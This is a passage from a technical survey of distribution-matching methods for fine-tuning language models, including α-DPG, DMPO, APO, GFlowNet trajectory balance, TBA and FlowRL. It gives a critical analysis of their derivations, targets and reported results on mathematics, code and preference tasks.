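A second group of tasks required each text to contain a particular word. The words ranged from one that appeared in one in 1,000 of GPT-2's texts to one that appeared in eight in a million. Reverse KL from a filtered target is infinite for any policy that ever omits the word, so Go and colleagues could use only the other three divergences. The original forward-KL version of DPG did worst, even when they measured the results in forward KL. A larger batch reduced its noise, but it still did worse than the others.

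For a given target, one or a few versions usually did best on every measure. If the divergences differed mainly in their optima, each should have done best on its own measure. The results therefore suggest that training noise explains much of the difference in performance, at least for forward KL.

Total variation had trouble when the policy started close to its target. In one task, the goal was to raise a classifier's "regard" score for text about Muslims from 0.385 to 0.568, the score for text about Christians. Near the target, the policy and target give most responses similar probabilities, but total variation still gives every response +½ or −½, so the updates are mostly noise. Averaged over the methods, training raised the ratio of the Muslim score to the Christian score from 0.68 to 0.80, closing a little over a third of the gap.

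Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to give high alignment scores and low diversity, while forward KL tended to do the opposite. Jensen–Shannon was always on the Pareto frontier, so no other version beat it on both measures. Diversity was measured by entropy per token, which doesn't always reflect what a reader would notice. On the word tasks, reverse KL lowered entropy, but the generated sentences themselves showed no significant difference in diversity.

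Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task on GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Alignment scores rose with model size, and the ordering of the divergences stayed roughly the same. They take this as a sign that the findings will generalize to larger models, but results from one task and one family of models are weak evidence for that.

### Filtering out wrong answers with α-DPG

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) applies f-DPG to mathematical reasoning. Its target is the filtered distribution, in which a verifier removes wrong answers and the correct ones keep their relative proportions under the reference model. The partition function Z is the reference model's pass rate on the problem.

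To approach this target, Kruszewski and colleagues use α-divergences, a subfamily of f-divergences with an adjustable setting α. Forward KL is the limit at α = 0 and reverse KL is the limit at α = 1. Their method, α-DPG, gives each sampled response the weight

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

with a cap of 10 to limit noise. The table shows how this treats three kinds of answer.

| α | Correct, policy at a tenth of the target | Correct, policy at ten times the target | Wrong |
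|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +9 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 0.25 | +4.62 | −0.82 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +2.16 | −0.68 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.26 | −0.21 | −1 |
| 0.999 | +0.002 | −0.002 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, every correct answer has almost the same weight, so the update is practically REINFORCE with a pass-or-fail reward. At α = 0, rare correct answers get a large boost, but the update penalizes an overused correct answer nearly as much as a wrong one. Low values of α therefore preserve variety but reduce accuracy.

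Kruszewski and colleagues also prove an identity that separates these two concerns. Let s be the policy's total probability of a correct answer, and let π_A be the policy restricted to correct answers. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence is

(1 − s^α)/(α(1 − α)) + s^α D_α(π_A‖p).

The first term penalizes wrong answers and the second penalizes incorrect proportions among the right ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite, so accuracy dominates. As α approaches 0, the expression becomes −log s + KL(p‖π_A), in which both terms can matter.

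Suppose there are two correct answers and one wrong one, and the target splits evenly between the correct answers. One policy gives each correct answer 33 percent and the wrong answer 34 percent. Another gives the correct answers 80 and 10 percent and the wrong answer 10 percent. At α = 0, the first policy, which is more balanced, has the lower divergence, 0.42 against 0.57. At α = 0.5, the second policy, which is more accurate, has the lower divergence, 0.58 against 0.75, and at α = 0.9 the difference grows to 1.33 against 3.47.

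### Precision and coverage on Lean proofs

The experiments used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically. Kruszewski and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 10,000 solvable problems, with 200 held out for testing. They sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@256 measures coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct proof. Lemma entropy measures the variety of earlier results that the proofs use.

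| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, trained for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% | 2.45 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
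| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.98 | 69.8% | 83.5% | 2.88 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 2.69 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

ReMax, GPG, GRPO and RLOO are all policy-gradient methods, used here without a KL penalty except where the table lists one. Models trained with them solve far more problems on the first try than the starting model, but fewer within 256 tries. The starting model catches up with the GRPO model at about 16 tries. On one problem, the GRPO model produced the same proof 16 times in a row.

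As intended, raising the setting α from 0 to 0.997 increases precision by about ten points and steadily reduces the variety of lemmas, apart from small fluctuations. With α = 0.25, training left unsolved only three problems that the starting model could solve, many fewer than GRPO did.

α-DPG's advantage in coverage over the other methods that protect diversity is less clear. Of the 200 test problems, α = 0.25 covers fifteen more than GRPO, but only two more than GRPO trained for pass@k and three more than GRPO with a strong KL penalty. Coverage falls by nine problems when α moves from 0.96 to 0.97 and rises by four at 0.98, so runs at nearly identical settings differ by more than α-DPG's lead over those two methods. In the middle of the range, GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs matches the coverage of α = 0.9 and has slightly higher precision.

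The practical version estimates Z from only the four responses sampled for each problem. If the same four responses are used for both the estimate and the update, their ratios p/π always add up to four. A lone correct proof then gets a ratio of 4 whether it is common or rare, and rarity affects the update only when a group contains at least two correct proofs. The cap of 10 would also never apply. However, Kruszewski and colleagues report that low values of α are unstable without a cap, so their code may do something different. They found no clear advantage in estimating Z from 128 samples of the starting model instead.

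None of these policies is close to the target on test problems, since the target is always correct and the best pass@1 is 72 percent. At α = 0, wrong answers alone add at least −log 0.618, or 0.48, to the average forward KL. Kruszewski and colleagues don't report how well the policies preserve the target's proportions among correct proofs. Their results show that the choice of divergence can change the balance between precision and coverage, but they don't show that low-α policies sample in the target's proportions.

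### Matching a target within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, from May 2026, presents distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO) as an approximation to forward KL. DMPO avoids estimating Z by comparing the policy and the target within a group of sampled responses. The paper argues that GRPO collapses because it minimizes reverse KL, but its derivation suggests that the target is the cause. The derivation treats GRPO as the limit in which the temperature of a reward-based target goes to zero, so that the target puts all its probability on the best response. Minimizing forward KL toward that target would also cause collapse. DMPO both raises the temperature and changes the loss, so comparing it with GRPO can't isolate the effect of the KL's direction.

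For a group of G responses with rewards rᵢ, the target shares are

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(rⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. The policy's shares are

qᵢ = exp(φᵢ) / Σ exp(φⱼ), with φᵢ = log π(yᵢ)/Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the length of response i in tokens. Dividing by length keeps long responses from getting almost no share. DMPO then adds the squared error

(1/G) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

to the GRPO loss, multiplied by a coefficient λ. The main experiments use groups of eight, T = 1/15 and λ = 2.

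The DMPO paper replaces forward KL with squared error because squared error keeps the updates bounded. The paper also justifies the change by saying that squared error approximates KL when the two distributions are close. But forward and reverse KL have the same second-order approximation there, which divides each squared difference by pᵢ, and DMPO's loss omits that division. The loss is also symmetric in p and q, so it doesn't distinguish the forward direction from the reverse.

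### Zero loss without proportional sampling

*Beyond Mode Collapse* states as a proposition, without a proof, that if the matching loss goes to zero, then π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/T). This doesn't follow from the loss. Zero loss means pᵢ = qᵢ for every response in the group, so φᵢ = rᵢ/T + c for some constant c. Multiplying by length gives

π(yᵢ) = exp(Lᵢ(rᵢ/T + c)).

If two responses have the same reward and an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, the matching loss treats them as equal. But if one has 100 tokens and the other has 200, the policy produces the shorter one e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as often. Çağatan and Akgün's length-normalized objective had a similar problem.

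Even if all responses have the same length, the proposition holds in general only when that length is one token. If every response has L tokens, zero loss gives π ∝ exp(Lr/T), so the effective temperature is T/L. With 400 tokens, T = 1/15 and a reward gap of 0.01, the proposition implies that the better response is 1.16 times as likely as the other, but zero loss makes it e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times as likely.

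Training is also unlikely to reach zero loss when rewards differ much. For zero loss, a reward gap of 0.5 requires the worse response's typical token probability to be about 1,800 times lower than the better response's, so the policy would almost never sample it. The responses it does sample probably have similar average token probabilities, so each policy share is close to one eighth. The loss then raises the probability of responses whose target share exceeds one eighth and lowers the probability of the others, much as GRPO does. This may help explain why DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's during training, which the paper interprets as "structured diversity".

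### DMPO's results

NP-Bench is a set of hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes. Its quality ratio compares each solution with a conventional solver's and is zero for invalid solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 43.9 percent when trained with DMPO and 40.1 percent with GRPO. It gave valid solutions about 83 percent of the time with either method.

| Task group | GRPO | DMPO |
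|---|---|---|
| Graph | 30.5% | 25.6% |
| Schedule | 49.6% | 60.3% |
| Partition | 51.8% | 52.8% |
| Selection | 44.3% | 55.0% |
| Planning | 24.3% | 25.6% |
| Average | 40.1% | 43.9% |

DMPO's advantage comes almost entirely from two of the five groups, and it does worse on graph tasks. On a version of the benchmark with images, DMPO averaged 43.1 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, they averaged 44.5 and 42.5 percent, respectively.

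In the image version, the matching loss without GRPO scored 38.5 percent, about the same as GRPO alone. Replacing squared error with Jensen–Shannon gave 38.6 percent, and lowering T from 1/15 to 1/20 gave 38.2 percent. The gain therefore depends on a particular combination of loss and temperature, so distribution matching in general is a less convincing explanation for it.

The most direct evidence of variety comes from drawing 16 solutions to each problem in the image version. The quality ratio reached 58.3 percent with DMPO and 51.9 percent with GRPO, so DMPO's extra samples included better solutions. This supports the claim that DMPO explores more usefully than GRPO. The paper doesn't test for proportional sampling, which would require comparing each solution's frequency under the policy with its exponentiated reward.

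### Changing the divergence during training

A developer can also change the divergence during training. Kruszewski and colleagues propose, but leave to future work, an experiment that starts α-DPG with a low α and gradually raises it. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained with a high α throughout, the path of training would affect diversity. If both ended with the same coverage, that coverage would more likely depend on the best policy the restricted model can represent.

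*APO* (Wang, 2025) proposes a schedule of this kind. The loss moves from near forward KL toward reverse KL when the policy is both confident and improving, and moves back if rewards stop improving. APO numbers the α-divergences in the opposite direction, so its α falls from 0.9 to a minimum of 0.35 as the loss moves toward reverse KL. In tests on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, APO was competitive with GRPO and the related algorithm GSPO. Values of α below about 0.3 consistently made entropy collapse without clearly improving rewards.

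APO can't settle the question that Kruszewski and colleagues raise, because it has no fixed target. It samples eight responses and sets target shares from their standardized rewards, but it compares these shares with how far the policy has moved from its previous version. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct. With Wang's settings, a perfect match multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e^1.6, or about five. The updated policy becomes the next starting point, so another perfect match multiplies the odds by five again. Even with a perfect match at every step, the policy keeps moving toward the highest rewards and never reaches fixed proportions of better and worse answers.

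## GFlowNet fine-tuning

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build an object step by step and learn to sample each finished object x with probability proportional to a nonnegative reward R(x). An early use was molecule design, where a varied set of good candidates is more useful than a single best one. For language models, their main advantage is that their loss function works on responses from any source, without the importance weights that distributional policy gradients (DPG) need.

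### Flow through partial responses

*Trajectory balance* (2022) compares a GFlowNet to water running through pipes. All the water enters at a starting state, such as an empty text, and divides wherever there is a choice of next step. An amount R(x) comes out at each finished object x. Inflow equals outflow at every state in between, so the amount entering equals the sum of all R(x), which is the partition function Z. If a policy chooses each step with probability equal to that step's share of the outgoing flow, it finishes at x with probability R(x)/Z.

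The flow through a partial response is the total reward of all its possible completions. In the DPG example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 5, 4 and 1, so the total flow is 10. If A and B begin with the same token and C begins with a different one, the flow through the shared token is 9, and the policy should choose that token 90 percent of the time. It should then continue to A with probability 5/9, which gives A an overall probability of 50 percent.

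Molecules are more complicated because adding the same fragments in different orders can give the same molecule, so a molecule's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it. An entropy bonus alone would make a molecule with ten routes ten times too common. GFlowNets avoid this with a backward policy, which divides each molecule's reward among the routes that lead to it.

Generating text from left to right is the simple case because each token sequence can be built in only one way. The backward policy therefore always has probability one and drops out of the equations. Paraphrases are still separate sequences with separate rewards, so GFlowNets do not correct for the number of ways to word an idea.

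### The trajectory balance loss

A policy that samples text in proportion to reward satisfies Zπ(y) = R(y) for every response y. Whitammer and colleagues take the logarithm of both sides and square the difference:

L(y) = (log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))².

The expression inside the brackets is the residual, δ(y). If the loss is zero for every response, then π(y) = R(y)/Z, and Z must be the sum of all the rewards because probabilities add up to one. A developer can therefore train log Z along with the policy, without knowing Z in advance.

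Earlier GFlowNet losses, flow matching and detailed balance, compare flows at single states or steps, so information about the final reward has to spread backward through the sequence during training. Trajectory balance applies the reward to the whole response at once.

The table shows the loss for a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent, with the correct Z of 10. The last two rows show how one step of gradient descent changes the three logits on average, before multiplying by the learning rate.

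| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward R | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Zπ | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Residual δ | +0.47 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Loss δ² | 0.22 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Step, samples from the policy | −0.37 | +0.32 | +0.05 |
| Step, all three sampled equally often | −0.80 | +0.86 | −0.06 |

Both ways of sampling lower A, which is too common, and raise B, which is too rare.

### On-policy and off-policy training

When the samples come from the policy itself, the average gradient of the loss is

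E[∇L(y)] = 2E[δ(y) ∇ log π(y)] = 2∇KL(π‖p),

where p(y) = R(y)/Z is the target. An error in log Z makes no difference here, because it adds the same constant to every residual and so acts as a baseline. On-policy trajectory balance therefore follows the gradient of reverse KL.

To aim for the reference-weighted target, a developer sets R(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). With this reward and on-policy samples, GFlowNet training has the same target as standard RLHF, and its average update points in the same direction. Papers often describe GFlowNet training as diversity-seeking, in contrast to ordinary reinforcement learning, but in this setting any difference in diversity must come from other factors, such as the noise in the updates or the choice of samples.

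The distinctive advantage of GFlowNet fine-tuning is that it can train on off-policy samples without importance weights. The squared residuals are never negative, and all of them are zero when π = p, so the target minimizes the average loss over samples from any source that can produce every response. The samples can come from an old version of the policy, another model or a dataset. DPG can also use such samples, but it needs importance weights. If a response is 400 times rarer than the target requires, its weight is 400, while its residual is only about −6.

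When samples come from a source other than the policy, the average gradient no longer matches that of reverse KL, as the sign change for C in the table shows. The guarantee also assumes that the policy can represent the target. If it can't, the best fit depends on where the samples come from, because the loss gives more weight to responses that are sampled more often.

### Estimating Z and using shorter segments

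With many prompts, each prompt has its own Z. One option is to train a small network that predicts log Z from the prompt. Another, called VarGrad, estimates it from K responses to the same prompt:

log Z ≈ (1/K) Σ [log R(yⱼ) − log π(yⱼ)].

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. If the batch contains A and B from the example, the two terms are 1.83 and 3.69, and their average is 2.76. This is above the true log Z of 2.30, but the residuals of +0.93 and −0.93 still lower the probability of A and raise that of B. VarGrad in effect compares responses with each other, and its loss is the variance of log π − log R within the batch. If all K samples are the same response, the loss is zero however wrong the policy is.

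Subtrajectory balance applies the same idea to part of a response. Let F be the flow through a partial response, with F equal to R once the response is complete. For the segment from token i + 1 to token j, the loss is

(log F(y₁…yᵢ) + log π(yᵢ₊₁…yⱼ | y₁…yᵢ) − log F(y₁…yⱼ))².

Subtrajectory balance becomes trajectory balance when the segment covers the whole response, and detailed balance when it covers one token. In the example, the policy chooses the token shared by A and B with the correct probability, 90 percent, so the first segment has a residual of zero. The error for A comes entirely from the next token, where the policy continues to A with probability 8/9 instead of 5/9. Subtrajectory balance can locate this error, while trajectory balance penalizes both tokens.

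The drawback of finer-grained losses is that the model has to learn a flow for every partial response. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that whole-response losses can have noisy gradients, but they reduce the noise by sampling more responses per prompt and leave finer-grained losses to future work.

### The first use in language models

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) brought GFlowNet fine-tuning to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. Their target distributions come from the model's own probabilities instead of human preferences. One is the tempered distribution, proportional to p(y)^(1/T), where p is the original model and T is a temperature. Another is proportional to p(y) multiplied by a constraint. A third is for filling in a missing middle section z between given texts x and y, and is proportional to p(xzy).

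These targets are hard to sample from one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with either of two tokens, each with probability one half. The first token has one continuation, and the second has ten equally likely ones. At T = ½, the target squares the probability of each whole text, which gives a weight of 0.25 to the text that starts with the first token and 0.0025 to each of the others. The first token's share should therefore be 91 percent. Lowering the temperature token by token leaves it at 50 percent, because the adjustment doesn't account for later choices. GFlowNet fine-tuning accounts for them during training, so sampling afterward takes no more compute than ordinary generation, which is the "amortizing" in the title.

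The same approach applies to chain-of-thought reasoning, where x is a question, y is its answer and z is the reasoning between them. The target gives more probability to reasoning that is likely under the original model and leads to the answer. With a 6-billion-parameter model and only ten labeled examples, Hu, Jain and colleagues scored 10.9 percentage points higher than supervised fine-tuning at classifying sentences as subjective or objective. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, they report a 63 percent advantage over supervised fine-tuning and PPO. These results suggest that sampling several lines of reasoning helps when data is scarce, but accuracy on these tasks doesn't measure how closely the samples follow the target.

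### Separating generation from training

On-policy algorithms usually alternate between generating responses and updating the model, which leaves some of the hardware idle. Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA) can train on old samples, so it does both at once. Several "searcher" GPUs continuously generate responses and store them in a shared buffer, while a "trainer" GPU draws batches from the buffer and updates the policy. The searchers receive new copies of the policy at regular intervals. TBA trains toward the reference-weighted target, as in standard RLHF.

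Bartoldson and colleagues first tested TBA on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter model that solved 40.3 percent of the test problems before reinforcement learning. After 82 minutes of training on four GPUs, the model averaged 54.6 percent over three runs. Training was nearly 50 times faster than with VinePPO, the only other method with comparable accuracy, though VinePPO's training time is an estimate. Compared with an asynchronous version of DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, TBA was 1.5 times as fast and 1.8 percentage points more accurate.

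The preference-tuning task was summarizing Reddit posts. A larger reward model judged the summaries, and perplexity served as a rough measure of distance from the reference model. The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model were nearly identical across methods:

| Method | Perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 1.13 | 85% |
| PPO | 1.14 | 86% |
| RLOO | 1.13 | 82% |
| TBA | 1.13 | 86% |

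The benefit was again mainly speed. TBA was about five times as fast as asynchronous DPO, and 3.8 times as fast with a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

These runs were far from preference matching. Bartoldson and colleagues started with β = 1 and cut it to 0.05 after an eighth of the training steps, because this raised the win rate. At β = 0.05, a 70:30 preference multiplies the reference model's odds by (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million. They did not measure response variety or matching error on these two tasks.

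Old samples were also less useful than the theory might suggest. Bartoldson and colleagues tested how often the trainer should draw from the most recent samples instead of the whole buffer. The win rate was 80 percent when the trainer drew from recent samples 60 percent of the time, 82 percent at 50 percent, and 67 percent at 40 percent. The mathematics runs used recent samples 95 percent of the time. The balance loss has the right minimum for any broad source of samples, but a finite training run still needs responses that the current policy is likely to produce.

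### Trajectory balance for other divergences

Squared error leads to reverse KL when training is on-policy. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, show that other functions of the residual lead to other f-divergences. From the previous section, the gradient of an f-divergence is E[f′(π/p) ∇ log π]. Since π/p = exp(δ), a loss ℓ(δ) has this average gradient on the policy's own samples if its slope is

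ℓ′(δ) = f′(exp(δ)) − f′(1).

Subtracting f′(1) changes nothing on average and puts the minimum of the loss at δ = 0. Integrating the slope gives the loss. The table shows three examples, including Pearson's χ², which is even more mode-seeking than reverse KL.

| Divergence | Loss ℓ(δ) | Policy at a tenth of the target | Policy at ten times the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | e^(−δ) + δ − 1 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
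| Reverse KL | δ²/2 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Pearson χ² | e^δ − δ − 1 | 1.40 | 6.70 |

On-policy, these losses give the same average updates as f-DPG. Their advantage is that each one is also valid on samples from other sources.

The estimate of Z depends on the loss. Fawkes and Hartford use the value that minimizes the loss over the batch. For squared error, this is the VarGrad average. For forward KL, it is the average of R/π, which DPG also uses.

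A small β creates a numerical problem. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.005, the factor exp(r/β) can reach e²⁰⁰. Fawkes and Hartford therefore use a tempered loss, ℓ(βδ)/β, which still has its minimum at δ = 0. Tempering also changes the divergence. For forward KL, the slope of the tempered loss is 1 − (p/π)^β, which is proportional to the slope for an α-divergence with α = 1 − β. At β = 0.005, α is 0.995, which is practically reverse KL (α = 1). The tempered Pearson loss similarly has α = 1.005 instead of 2. The labels "forward KL" and "Pearson" describe the losses before tempering, so the tempered losses may behave more alike than their names suggest.

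In the language-model experiments, Fawkes and Hartford trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. The training data came from policies 50 steps out of date. Standard GRPO did not work with this delay, and a version of PPO optimized for asynchronous training gave inconsistent results across models. The tempered losses needed no clipping or importance weights. Over 300 steps and three random seeds, there was a trade-off between entropy and reward depending on the loss, and the more mode-covering losses led to higher entropy.

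This supports the claim that the losses tolerate stale data and can adjust diversity, but entropy doesn't show whether a model matches its target. An experiment with an image model comes closer to testing that. Its target gave each even handwritten digit an equal share. Standard trajectory balance produced too many 0s and 6s, while some of the other losses sampled the digits more evenly.

Fawkes and Hartford also point out that the training of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two large language models, used a loss of this family. It bases its estimate of log Z on the average reward and replaces the reference model with the policy that generated the samples. As in APO, the target therefore changes with every update of that policy and doesn't set fixed proportions.

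### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning and code, and present the method as a shift from maximizing reward to matching a reward distribution. They start from a target proportional to π_ref(y) exp(b·r(y)), with b = 15. This is the target of standard RLHF with β = 1/15, and their theoretical analysis minimizes reverse KL to it.

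The loss used in the experiments differs from ordinary trajectory balance in several ways:

w · (log Z + (1/L) log π(y) − b·r̂(y) − (1/L) log π_ref(y))².

Here L is the response's length in tokens. Zhu and colleagues divide by L because responses can have up to 8,000 tokens, and summing that many log-probabilities made the gradients explode. A three-layer network predicts log Z from the prompt. The normalized reward r̂ is the response's reward minus the average for its group of eight, divided by the group's standard deviation. The weight w is the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, clipped to stay near one.

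### What FlowRL's loss targets

Setting the loss to zero and solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(L·(b·r̂(y) − log Z)).

The length now multiplies the reward, much as it does in DMPO. If half the answers in a group are correct, r̂ is +1 for the correct ones and −1 for the others. With b = 15, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens then gains a factor of e³⁰⁰⁰⁰ over a wrong one of the same length. When all answers have the same length, the target is nearly the same as the filtered one.

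When correct answers differ in length, the target favors the longer ones. The constant log Z must make the probabilities of the correct answers add up to one, and it raises each answer's log-probability in proportion to its length. Suppose half of the reference model's correct answers have 1,000 tokens and the other half have 2,000. If the reference model is right 50 percent of the time, a filtered target would keep the 50:50 split, but zero FlowRL loss requires 39 percent short answers and 61 percent long ones. If the reference model is right only 10 percent of the time, zero loss requires 20 percent short answers and 80 percent long ones.

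Even this target varies from group to group. A correct answer has r̂ = 1 when half its group is correct, but 2.65 when it is the only correct answer among eight. When all eight are correct, their rewards are equal, so r̂ carries no information. The network that predicts log Z takes only the prompt as input, so it can't adjust to this variation.

The training updates are probably closer to GRPO than one would expect from the formula. With b = 15, the reward term is +15 or −15 in an evenly split group. If training has changed the average log-probability per token by 0.1, the policy term is 0.1, or 150 times smaller. The residual then depends almost entirely on the reward, with log Z acting as a baseline. This makes the update approximately a policy gradient that uses group-normalized rewards and divides by length. The balance term could limit the policy only after token probabilities had changed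 enough to offset 15 units of reward.

### FlowRL's results

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters for mathematics and a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters for code. The table shows accuracy averaged over 16 samples per problem, except for the Codeforces rating.

| Test | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 32B | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |
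| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7B | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.1% | 32.8% | 37.4% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 1403 | 1314 | 1549 |

The abstract's gains of 10.0 points over GRPO and 5.1 over PPO come from the 32B model. The gains at 7B are smaller and don't extend to every benchmark. On AMC 2023, the 7B FlowRL model scored 54.5 percent, compared with 63.4 for PPO and 64.5 for GRPO. On Minerva, the 32B GRPO model scored 19.0 percent, below the untrained model's 27.0, which suggests that the baseline may not have been trained as well as possible.

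GPT-4o-mini gave FlowRL's solutions to competition problems nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's, the highest of the other methods. Greater diversity should increase the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. But on LiveCodeBench, FlowRL beat PPO by 2.3 points in average accuracy and by only 1.8 points when one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough, so most of the benefit seems to be in average accuracy. And in the experiments with inverse probability scaling, FlowRL found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of three kinds of puzzle.

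Removing the clipped weight w from FlowRL lowered the 7B model's average from 35.6 to 26.7 percent, well below PPO and GRPO. This is the most revealing ablation because w corrects for stale samples and does not define the target distribution. FlowRL may be useful for training reasoning models, but its results are weak evidence that proportional sampling helps.

### What a small loss guarantees

The original proof covers a loss of exactly zero, which real training never reaches. In October 2026, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bounded the sampling error when the loss is small but positive. For text, the argument starts with the sum of the two KL divergences, known as symmetric KL:

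KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖π) = Σ (π(y) − p(y)) log[π(y)/p(y)] = Σ (π(y) − p(y)) δ(y).

The last step holds even if the estimate of Z is wrong, because the differences between π and p add up to zero. Let μ be the distribution of the training samples, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences between π and p, which is at most 2. A standard inequality then gives

KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖π) ≤ D √(C · E[δ²]),

where the average is over μ. The coverage ratio C is the largest value of |π(y) − p(y)| / (D·μ(y)) for any response. It is large when the training samples rarely include a response on which the policy and target disagree.

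In the three-response example, the symmetric KL is 0.56. With samples from the policy, the average squared residual is 0.37 and C is 5, which gives a bound of 0.82. Sampling the three responses equally often raises the average squared residual but lowers C to 1.5, which tightens the bound to 0.62.

The loss can be low even when coverage is poor. Suppose two responses each have a reward of 1, so the target is 50:50, but the policy produces the second only once in a million samples. If the learned Z is 1 instead of 2, the residual for the first response is practically zero. The second has a residual of −13.8, but it is so rare that the average on-policy loss is only 0.0002. A developer watching the loss would think that training had succeeded, although the policy misses half the target. The bound still holds, but C is about 500,000. Hu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't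 compute the distribution of disagreements in practice, so the theorem shows which samples are needed but doesn't provide a usable test for large models.

They also consider training that stops where the gradient is close to zero. Some of the remaining imbalance may be impossible to reduce with any small change to the parameters, and they call the size of this part parameterization incompleteness. It is zero if every flow or choice has its own free parameter, but it may not be zero for a neural network. Under smoothness and coverage assumptions, the expected symmetric KL after T steps is of order ε + 1/√T, where ε measures this incompleteness and does not shrink with more training.

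### Reinforcing responses that are too rare

*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) also addresses coverage. In on-policy training, the policy determines both the residuals and the samples, so the full gradient of the expected loss has two parts, like the gradient of a reward that depends on the policy. The first part, E[∇L(y)], corrects the residuals of the sampled responses. The second, E[L(y) ∇ log π(y)], lowers the average loss by making responses with large residuals less common, even when their probability should increase. In the 50:50 example, this would make the neglected response even rarer. Standard GFlowNet training leaves out the second part.

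Dall'Antonia and colleagues looked for a way to use this term constructively. Reversing its sign would increase the probability of every response with a large residual, including those that are already too common, and training could converge to a distribution other than the target. Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics (NRD), adds the reversed term only when the residual is negative, meaning the policy produces the response too rarely relative to the current estimate of Z.

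In the three-response example, NRD raises the weight on a sample of B from 2.77 under the ordinary loss to 4.69, and leaves the weight on A at −0.94. The extra term is the square of the residual, so it shrinks quickly as the policy approaches the target. Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of trajectories that each have a free logit, NRD and ordinary trajectory balance have the same single equilibrium that gives every trajectory nonzero probability, which is the target. They report that NRD converged faster and explored more efficiently than standard trajectory balance on multimodal distribution-matching and structured-generation benchmarks, without a separate exploration model.

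With purely on-policy samples, NRD can reinforce a rare response only after the policy has produced it. If the policy produces a response once in a million samples, a stronger update doesn't make that response first appear any sooner.

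## How closely trained models reach their targets

Few experiments so far have measured matching error, which is the difference between the trained policy and its target distribution. Most measured quantities related to proportional sampling, such as entropy, win rates or the number of distinct correct answers.

### Why matching error is hard to measure

Substituting p(y) = P(y)/Z into the two KL divergences gives

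Reverse KL = E_π[log(π(y)/P(y))] + log Z

Forward KL = E_p[log(P(y)/π(y))] − log Z,

where E_π averages over the policy's responses and E_p over the target's. As with any energy-based target, Z is unknown, and the samples from the target that forward KL needs are usually unavailable.

The papers on distributional policy gradients (DPG) get around this by estimating everything from the model's own samples with importance weights. This fails when the policy rarely or never produces some of the target's responses. In the earlier example, two responses each have a reward of 1, and the policy produces the second only once in a million samples. A batch of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain only the first response. The estimate of Z is then 1 instead of 2, and both estimated KLs are zero, although the true reverse KL is 0.69 and the true forward KL is 6.2. The impossible forward KL of 0.00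 that Korbak and colleagues reported for PPO on the "WikiLeaks" task may be an error of this kind.

PM divergence compares two responses at a time, so it doesn't require computing Z. However, it can't detect when a model produces both responses far too often or far too rarely relative to all other responses.

### Measuring both divergences with exact samples

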